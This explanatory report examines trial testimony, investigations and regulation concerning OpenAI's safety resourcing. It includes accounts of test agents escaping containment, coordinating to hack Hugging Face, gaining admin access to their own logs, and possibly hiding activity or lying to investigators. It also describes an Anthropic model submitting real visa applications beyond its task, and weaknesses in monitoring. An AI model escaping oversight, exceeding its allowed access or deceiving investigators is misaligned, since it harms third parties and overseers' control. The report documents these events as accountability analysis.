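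A court can order a company to produce all of these. But neither The Mendocino Voice nor the Business Insider article reports a figure from Campbell, who worked on the other team. It is unclear whether any of the exhibits contained one. The verdict didn't settle the dispute, because the jurors never reached any question about how OpenAI had treated its safety teams. Neither Leike nor Kahn's sources made their claims under oath.

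### What Altman said about a safety review

OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed new models before release. On 6 May the jury watched a video deposition of Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need this review. When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, Murati answered "no", which *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reports.

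Tasha McCauley, a former director, gave a similar account in her own video deposition, but she said the model was GPT-4 Turbo and Altman's false statement concerned its launch in India. Murati is the better witness on this point because Altman was speaking to her, whereas McCauley may have heard about it secondhand. There may also have been two incidents, since Molo asked another witness about a complaint that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 without OpenAI's safety review.

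It is also uncertain whether GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review. Molo contended that Altman had released it without one. But according to TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, Murati checked with OpenAI's general counsel, Jason Kwon, and made sure the model went through the review anyway. TokenFeed is a weak source that seems to summarise other outlets' coverage. If its account is right, and Murati was talking about the same model, her testimony is evidence that Altman was dishonest but not that OpenAI released a model without review. The deployment safety board's records should show what it reviewed and when.

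McCauley and another former director, Helen Toner, explained why they had voted to fire Altman. McCauley said the directors had come to doubt whether they could believe him, The Mendocino Voice reported. Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He said he later supported Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed.

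This matters for safety resourcing because directors who can't rely on the chief executive for accurate information will struggle to find out whether a safety team is getting what the company promised. But the three acted together to remove Altman and had shared their concerns with one another, so their accounts are not independent. None of their testimony in these reports includes a figure for staff or computing power.

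Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Molo said that people who had done business with Altman had called him a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He did not explain in either answer what he had told Murati.

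Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, who said that directors should not tolerate a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and lying about it. Schizer was assuming that Molo's version of events was true, so his opinion is not evidence that those events happened. OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether OpenAI couldn't pursue any part of its mission for lack of money, given that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth about $200 billion. Schizer said it could have had more. The question was relevant to the dispute about the charity's finances, but the value of the nonprofit's stake doesn't show whether researchers had the chips they needed.

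### Testimony from a rival's lawsuit

OpenAI called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Even if that was Musk's motive, it doesn't make Campbell's or Murati's testimony false. His motive had more effect on which witnesses the jury heard and what the lawyers asked them. Musk's side called people who had left OpenAI unhappy or had tried to remove Altman. Once his lawyers had a damaging answer, they had little reason to ask for details that might soften it.

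The judge also gave each side a fixed number of hours, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Any time Musk's lawyers spent on a safety team's computing budget would have left less for the Microsoft deal, which was closer to what they had to prove. The judge barred Stuart Russell, a prominent AI safety researcher, from using the word "extinction" because she thought it would prejudice the jury. That was reasonable in a trial about a charity's structure, but a forum judging whether OpenAI spent enough on safety would have to consider how severe the risks were.

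OpenAI's lawyers used cross-examination to turn the safety argument against Musk. Lead lawyer William Savitt implied that Musk worried more about safety when somebody else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Musk said running an AI company for profit creates "some safety risk" and admitted that this applied to xAI. He also failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). The lawyers fairly questioned Musk's sincerity, but both companies may have neglected safety.

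Having a rival as the plaintiff had one advantage, because Musk could afford a trial and, unlike Boeing's shareholders and most of the states suing Meta, did not settle. The public therefore heard Altman and people who had worked closely with him answer questions under oath. Murati now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, so she may also gain if OpenAI's reputation suffers. But she was describing a conversation she had taken part in, and a deliberate lie about it would have exposed her to prosecution for perjury. That makes her account much stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation in the press, though it falls short of a finding.

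### A verdict about timing

The nine jurors began deliberating at 8:30 am on 18 May and had a verdict by 10:23. They unanimously decided that Musk had sued too late and answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The jury was only advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have disagreed, but she accepted its decision and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft for aiding the alleged breach.

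Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. He filed on 5 August 2024, so the claim was late if he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach before August 2021. Musk argued that the breach wasn't complete, or that he wasn't aware of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019.

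Savitt told reporters that the jury's decision was substantive, not technical. That was reasonable, since the jurors had to weigh evidence about what Musk knew and when. But Savitt also said they had found that Musk's stories were "just that: stories, not facts". This overstates the decision, because the jurors made no finding on whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. Neither they nor the judge decided whether Campbell or Murati was right about safety.

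The verdict came 651 days after Musk filed the federal suit. He had first sued in a state court in February 2024. The case moved fairly quickly for such litigation because Gonzalez Rogers set an early trial for a few claims of public importance. In March 2025 she had said that the whole case was unlikely to be ready until 2027 or 2028, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. The time to a finding on the safety claims can't be measured, since nobody reached one.

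Musk announced on 19 May that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). It is unclear how far the appeal has progressed. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding". The appeals court will almost certainly consider only a narrow legal question, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. If Musk wins the appeal, he will probably need a second trial to prove the breach, and the jurors could decide whether OpenAI broke its promises about nonprofit status and open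 source without ruling on how it treated its safety teams.

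## Four inquiries into OpenAI after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, less than two months after the verdict in Musk v. Altman, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

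Earlier complaints about OpenAI's dissolved safety teams mostly concerned possible future harm. The attack gave outsiders an event to investigate. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated with OpenAI's consent. House Democrats and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent the company questions, and California's attorney general subpoenaed it and then sued.

### What two employees had told executives

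On 29 September, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests "needed to move forward as quickly as possible" so that OpenAI could release the models on time, according to the passage quoted in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols.

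The Times' reporters saw the emails, which makes them much stronger evidence than an anonymous recollection. But the emails aren't public, so outsiders don't know exactly when the employees sent them, what they asked for or how much it would have cost. Executives replied to the warning, so it would be more accurate to say that they rejected it than to say, as the Times did, that they ignored it. Boeing's Scott Campbell similarly answered Ed Pierson and kept the production line running. Only the two employees' word supports the claim that nothing changed afterwards.

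OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took every safety concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, according to a Chinese summary of the story (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). His statement is too general to settle whether the exchange happened as the Times described it.

Other evidence supports the employees' underlying complaint. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* says four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures told Reuters that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that OpenAI's technical report showed the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack. The technical report is better evidence because OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate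 its own mistakes. But neither source shows what anyone told the executives.

Better monitoring might have prevented the attack. OpenAI said in late October that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the incident, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. This helps the employees' case, although OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the replay. Alerts are also useful only if somebody acts on them. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and the company let its evaluations continue both times, according to a letter from Casar (2026), the Texas congressman who led the House Democrats' inquiry.

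### METR's investigation

OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to work at its offices for a total of six days between 29 July and 16 August. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, worked for Redwood Research, another safety organisation, and was on contract to METR.

The investigators got an unusually detailed record. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts because they had complained of gaps. If OpenAI had only wanted favourable publicity, it would probably have stopped after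 the first visit.

But OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out earlier incidents during training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's handling of the incident and its plans to prevent another were also out of scope. The two employees had sent their emails months before the attack, so the emails almost certainly fell outside the period too. METR had seven questions to answer, including which models took part, how the agents cooperated and whether they hid what they were doing. None was about who at OpenAI had known of the risk.

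OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR wrote that it had noted in the text every redaction that was important to its conclusions. It changed some of the draft's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. METR took no payment for the work, but it used free credits for OpenAI's models that it valued at roughly $400,000.

METR's investigators also acknowledged that some of their decisions about drafting and redactions were affected by knowing that a report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They stood by their conclusions. An investigator with subpoena power has less reason to worry about this, because the company can't decline the next investigation.

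A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted OpenAI to offer "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The contrast is fair, because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cut off Boeing's access to its investigation after Boeing released information without permission, whereas OpenAI decided what the people investigating it could release.

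The evidence posed problems that aircraft investigators don't face. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents had gained administrator access to the computers that stored them. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages much, but couldn't rule it out. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident they would have if it had lied. METR said it could not have done a similar investigation in the time without AI, which is believable given the amount of material.

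METR published its 91-page report on 26 August, 41 days after Hugging Face's announcement and 28 days after the investigators first arrived. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. The report gives outsiders good evidence of how the agents behaved, and it came out faster than the reports of the Rogers Commission and the Columbia board. OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen that account beforehand and did not check it.

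### What House Democrats asked

The first request from Congress came on 3 August from Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat. They asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). It is unclear whether the company gave one.

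A week later, Greg Casar and 28 other Democrats, including Ramirez, sent Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, 23 questions. The letter, published by Representative Casar's office (2026), gave OpenAI two weeks to reply. The members wanted the incident logs made public. They asked when the agents had escaped, whether OpenAI had been monitoring them, which safeguards it should have had and how often its models had reached the internet without permission.

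In Question 6, the most important for the insider claim, the Democrats asked whether anyone inside or outside OpenAI had warned the company that it was at risk of such an incident and, if so, what it had done. They asked this seven weeks before the Times reported the two employees' emails.

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. Casar wrote that the company mostly pointed to material it or others had published, including a conference presentation, a blog post and METR's report. According to *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026), the company told the Democrats it was building automated shutdown capabilities. OpenAI did not send the logs.

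Casar called the reply insufficient and listed what was missing. OpenAI had not said how many times its models had reached the internet without authorisation, although a footnote in its reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026". It had not addressed reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. It also had not said how it had classified the models under its own safety framework before testing them, or whether it had told law enforcement about the attack. Casar also complained that OpenAI had given "hand-picked investigators" only six days of supervised access. Casar is not a neutral judge, but his letter links to the reply, so readers can check his complaints.

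He set a new deadline of 15 September. OpenAI doesn't appear to have satisfied the Democrats, because he and 19 colleagues wrote again on 29 October. By then they had read the Times story, and they pointed out that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned the employees' warnings, Constantin reported.

That omission looks bad, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI deliberately misled anyone. Whoever drafted the reply may not have known about the emails. OpenAI could also argue that the employees had warned about monitoring in general, while the Democrats had asked about the risk of "such an incident". The federal false-statement law probably wouldn't apply to the reply, since it covers committee investigations and the Democrats wrote as individual members.

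The October letter contained 11 sets of questions, to be answered by 13 November, and a request that Altman promise not to fire employees who share safety information. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered.

The Democrats had known from the start that they couldn't compel answers, because the Republican majority controlled the committees' subpoenas. On 10 August they also asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, in a letter published by Representative Casar's office (2026). Either Johnson or a Republican committee chair could have called the executives, although The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* said that only Johnson could. Nobody appears to have done so by early December. Democrats take over the committees on 3 January 2027, and could then put question 6 to OpenAI's executives under oath.

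### Hawley's inquiry in the Senate

Hawley belonged to the majority, so his inquiry had better prospects. *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) first reported it on 10 September. According to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the agents' behaviour. He made this accusation before seeing OpenAI's answers, though OpenAI's own report had already shown that the company missed warning signs.

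Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to OpenAI separately and asked for answers by 24 September. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* described the senators as members of the same subcommittee of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. In the letter, published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), he argued for his bill to require independent audits of AI companies. He also quoted an anonymous OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that, from outside, the attack felt "like a big warning shot". That remark is a reasonable basis for a question, but senators would need to find the employee, or the records behind the remark, to test it.

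It is unclear whether OpenAI answered either senator. Hawley doesn't appear to have held a hearing on the incident or announced a subpoena by early December. A hearing would have been hard to miss, but committees can issue subpoenas without announcing them. Hawley's inquiry carried a much more realistic threat than Casar's letters, but there is no public evidence that it got more information.

### California's subpoenas and lawsuit

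Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, could demand records without anyone else's vote. On 1 October he revealed that he had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. On 16 November he sued the company and its controlling foundation in San Francisco Superior Court.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws rather than the state's newer law on frontier AI. One is the unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other allows public authorities to stop a public nuisance, and New Mexico had won a public nuisance claim against Meta in August. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight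 while knowing that its testing environment was flawed. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it pay penalties and give up profits from the practices he describes.

Bonta says in the complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Casar had asked in his letter how often OpenAI's models escaped their limits and got no figure, so this is some evidence that a body with subpoena power can find out things that can't be learned by letter.

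The number comes from Bonta's description of what OpenAI told his office, so it is a reported admission rather than a finding until a court has examined OpenAI's written answer to the state. That answer would show what OpenAI conceded if the company disputes the figure. The complaint's introduction doesn't explain what counted as losing control, so an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website might count the same as one that attacked another company.

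Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "continues to stonewall" his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. These allegations are specific enough for a judge to check by comparing the subpoenas with what OpenAI sent.

OpenAI disagreed. Pusateri told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to, had published detailed technical and independent reports, and had strengthened its safeguards. He also said the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the allegation about the subpoenas. OpenAI may have had better reasons for holding records back, such as trade secrets or unfixed security flaws. Bonta also sued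 only 46 days after he made the first subpoena public, which isn't long for a large document request. Prosecutors in the Boeing case complained of six months of frustration before the company began to help.

It is unclear whether Bonta asked a judge to enforce the subpoenas, but the lawsuit gives him another way to get the records. If it survives OpenAI's likely attempts to have it dismissed, his lawyers could use discovery to obtain the two employees' emails, the executives' replies and any record of what OpenAI did next, and to question the people involved under oath. According to 杨, employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made most of the daily decisions about security, so both would be obvious witnesses.

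The emails would be relevant to both the employees' claim and Bonta's case. If executives knew that monitoring was inadequate while OpenAI promised the public constant oversight, he would have much stronger evidence of deception. A New Mexico judge similarly found that Meta kept making promises after employees had warned that it couldn't keep them. A court could decide whether OpenAI deceived the public without determining whether extra monitoring would have stopped the attack.

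It may take years, however. New Mexico's child-safety suit against Meta took 840 days to reach a verdict. At that pace, a verdict against OpenAI would come in March 2029, unless the parties settle first.

### The firing of three safety researchers

At about the time the Times published its story, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), a commentary by three supporters of AI whistleblowers. The commentary plainly sides with the researchers but quotes both sides' accounts.

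OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. Constantin reported that the company had checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt, one of the three people who had carried out METR's investigation.

The researchers denied sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. They said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error, and had reported it within minutes. Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

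Neither account is proven. An AI company has good reasons to protect its secrets, and disappearing messages make it harder to find out whether an employee gave any away. But many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, and if the messages are gone, the researchers have also lost evidence that might have cleared them. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published evidence of what the researchers disclosed. A forum could compare the company's rules with the instructions it gave Korbak for dealing with evaluators, and question Greenblatt under oath about what he received.

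No forum has ruled on the firings, and it is unclear whether any of the three has filed a retaliation complaint. The two employees who sent the emails remain unnamed, so outsiders can't tell whether they have any connection with the firings, and the timing alone doesn't establish one.

Whoever is right, the firings will probably make other employees more careful about talking to outside investigators. METR relied on nine researchers who were willing to answer its questions. Employees who help the next evaluator may now wonder which conversations the company will later consider part of their job. According to Koch, Altman had said on 12 September that giving evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. Even with that access, evaluators would learn less if employees were nervous about talking to them.

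A subpoena gives an employee some protection, because an employer would find it hard to punish someone for obeying a legal order. It won't necessarily make the employee volunteer something nobody asked about, as Allan McDonald did after the Challenger accident. The three researchers no longer have jobs at OpenAI to lose, so they may talk more freely if Bonta or Congress calls them, but OpenAI's lawyers would certainly suggest that they hold a grudge.

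### How long it took

Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July is the best starting point for comparing the inquiries, since nobody outside the two companies seems to have known of the attack before then.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days from announcement |
|---|---|---|
| METR's investigators arrive at OpenAI | 29 July | 13 |
| House Democrats send 23 questions | 10 August | 25 |
| METR reports on the agents' behaviour | 26 August | 41 |
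| OpenAI replies to House Democrats | 31 August | 46 |
| Hawley's inquiry becomes public | 10 September | 56 |
| The Times reports the employees' warnings | 29 September | 75 |
| Bonta reveals California's subpoena | 1 October | 77 |
| California sues | 16 November | 123 |

Of the four, only METR had published findings by early December, and it reached them before the public knew of the employees' emails. None had published a finding on the employees' claim by 5 December, 67 days after the Times story. That is a short time compared with the Boeing and Facebook cases.

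### Staffing and budgets

None of the four inquiries has published a finding on how many people, or how much money and computing power, OpenAI assigned to monitoring its tests. Neither METR, in its seven questions, nor House Democrats, in their 23, asked about this. They asked whether OpenAI had monitored the agents, which the company could answer fully without revealing how many people did the monitoring. It is unclear whether Hawley's questions or Bonta's subpoenas covered staffing.

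Insiders had given investigators reasons to ask about OpenAI's monitoring. They told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once, which produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up, according to The Decoder. This could mean that the monitoring team was too small, that OpenAI had poor software for sorting the data, or that it was running more tests than any reasonable number of people could follow. Staff lists, shift records and requests for more help would show which explanation was right.

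OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among other teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI said on 18 August that it had not disbanded the team. As with Superalignment and Facebook's civic integrity team, the two sides may disagree about what counts as disbanding a team. A list of the team's members and their duties in June and September would probably settle the dispute, but no forum appears to have published one.

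OpenAI has since described a procedure that would make future staffing claims easier to test. Constantin reported that automated alerts now go to researchers and security engineers, who must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Meeting that limit requires enough qualified people on duty at night and at weekends. A court or committee could demand the duty rosters and the alert logs, which would show how often staff met the limit.

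## What regulators can demand about AI developers' safety resources

No American law in force in December 2026 appears to make a frontier developer report how many people work on safety, what it spends on them or how much computing power they get. A regulator can still demand these figures from a company it is investigating, but it has to connect the demand to a law it enforces. Usually the easiest way to do this is to point to a public promise the company may have broken. European regulators can also rely on a voluntary code that mentions safety resources directly.

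### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), developers covered by the act must publish a framework for managing risk, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

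The framework must describe the developer's internal governance and security practices, but the developer can do this without mentioning staff numbers, budgets or computing power. Publishing a figure carries some legal risk, because SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk or follows its own framework. An employee who knew the figure was false could report it to the state attorney general. A promise of "adequate resources" is harder to disprove from payroll records, so the law gives developers a reason to stay vague.

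A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted good-faith false statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. They also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm.

The narrower definition may explain why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack to the state. California officials said the attack fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The public can't request the reports that developers do file, because the bill, as the California Legislature drafted it, exempts them from the state's public records law. The exemption also covers employees' reports and developers' assessments of risk from internal use.

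Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, can ask about staffing without using SB 53, because a separate state law lets his office subpoena records and testimony. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes his subpoena to OpenAI as part of a formal investigation. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) lists inadequate monitoring among the allegations in his lawsuit. Whether the monitoring was adequate depends partly on how many people did it, so Bonta's lawyers would have good grounds to request staffing records. He does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53.

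### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law. The first items required in a transparency report are the developer's website, a way to contact it and the model's release date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A developer can supply these three items without revealing anything about its safety staff.

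New York has gone further than California by creating an office to oversee its law. The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers and has experience examining companies' records. The office can make rules, and Davis Polk notes that it will share enforcement with the state attorney general. Developers and members of the public will be able to report critical safety incidents to the office, so an employee could too, although a complaint that a team is too small would not count as an incident report.

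The new office might use its rulemaking power to require large developers to report staffing figures. This would be more useful than a subpoena to one company, because every developer would have to answer the same question and, if the office published the answers, outsiders could compare them. Developers would probably argue in court that the act did not authorize such a rule.

Congress could also override both state laws. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would do so. Three later bills would leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

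### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union comes closest to regulating safety resources directly. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm to the public. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to giving the people who manage these risks appropriate resources, including staff, money and computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

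The code doesn't set a minimum, so a developer could call 20 people appropriate while a former employee said the work needed 100. Regulators would then have to judge how much safety work a model requires, which is much harder than counting staff. But the commitment gives them a legitimate reason to ask for the numbers, whereas an American regulator usually has to rely on consumer protection or statements to investors.

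The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the act, the Commission can demand the documents a provider must keep and any further information needed to check compliance. If that information is insufficient or the Commission suspects systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious problem, it can use Article 93 to require changes or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market, as Constantin notes.

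A provider that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) gives the same limits. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, a much stronger deterrent than California's $1 million.

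But these articles don't let the AI Office search a developer's premises or question a manager under oath. It could learn how much computing power a team used without finding out why someone refused to provide more. It also has to protect trade secrets, so the public might never see the figure. Its most drastic power, ordering a model's recall, is for dangerous models and would be an odd response to a dispute about headcount unless the shortage had left a serious risk unaddressed.

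The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked providers of the most capable models extra questions about their duties on systemic risk. TIC's en la Web reported that more than 30 providers received requests, though some of these concerned copyright.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. It is unclear whether any of the requests covered staff numbers or computing budgets, though those about monitoring could have.

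The AI Act also exempts research and testing on models that a company hasn't yet released. Constantin reports that lawyers say this puts testing outside the act, and the summer's incidents happened during testing. The Commission can answer that the act expressly requires providers to deal with systemic risks arising from a model's development. The outcome of this dispute matters for claims about safety resources, because a team like Superalignment, which studied how to control future AI systems, may do little work on anything the company sells in Europe.

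### What federal agencies have asked for

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s founding statute lets it order companies to answer written questions about their business, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. The FTC could ask every frontier developer how many people worked on safety on a given date, and specify whom to count so that the answers are easier to compare.

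The agency has already used section 6(b) to study partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, sending orders to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet in January 2024. Its staff report, published just under a year later, described how developers had agreed to spend much of the cloud companies' investment on those companies' computing services. The study is good evidence that the FTC can obtain supply contracts, but the agency doesn't appear to have asked what share of the computing power went to safety. It also has to keep trade secrets confidential, so it often publishes combined figures instead of figures for each company.

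The FTC's current investigation has a different legal basis. On 14 October 2026 it sent civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi reported for Axios, citing a person familiar with the matter, that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards. The FTC also planned to make executives testify. Its questions about safeguards might produce staffing records, but it is looking for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, so it could close the case without deciding whether either company had enough safety staff.

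*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, the nonprofit that examined OpenAI's agents. METR might have useful evidence, but the prospect of a subpoena could make small research groups reluctant to investigate large companies.

The White House has relied mostly on requests and public pressure. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August 2026. After Anthropic reported this to the government, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose such incidents immediately. Three federal agencies published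 voluntary practices for handling them. It is unclear what penalty a developer would face for refusing to disclose an incident.

In September, developers also signed a White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding", Koch wrote. One of its four commitments was to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. An auditor with access to payrolls and computing logs could quickly check a developer's claim about its safety resources. But the developer will be the auditor's client, and unless the contract requires publication, outsiders may learn only that an audit took place.

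### Protection for employees who speak up

A regulator can ask better questions if an employee tells it which records exist. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. Giving a safety team too few people or chips generally isn't illegal either.

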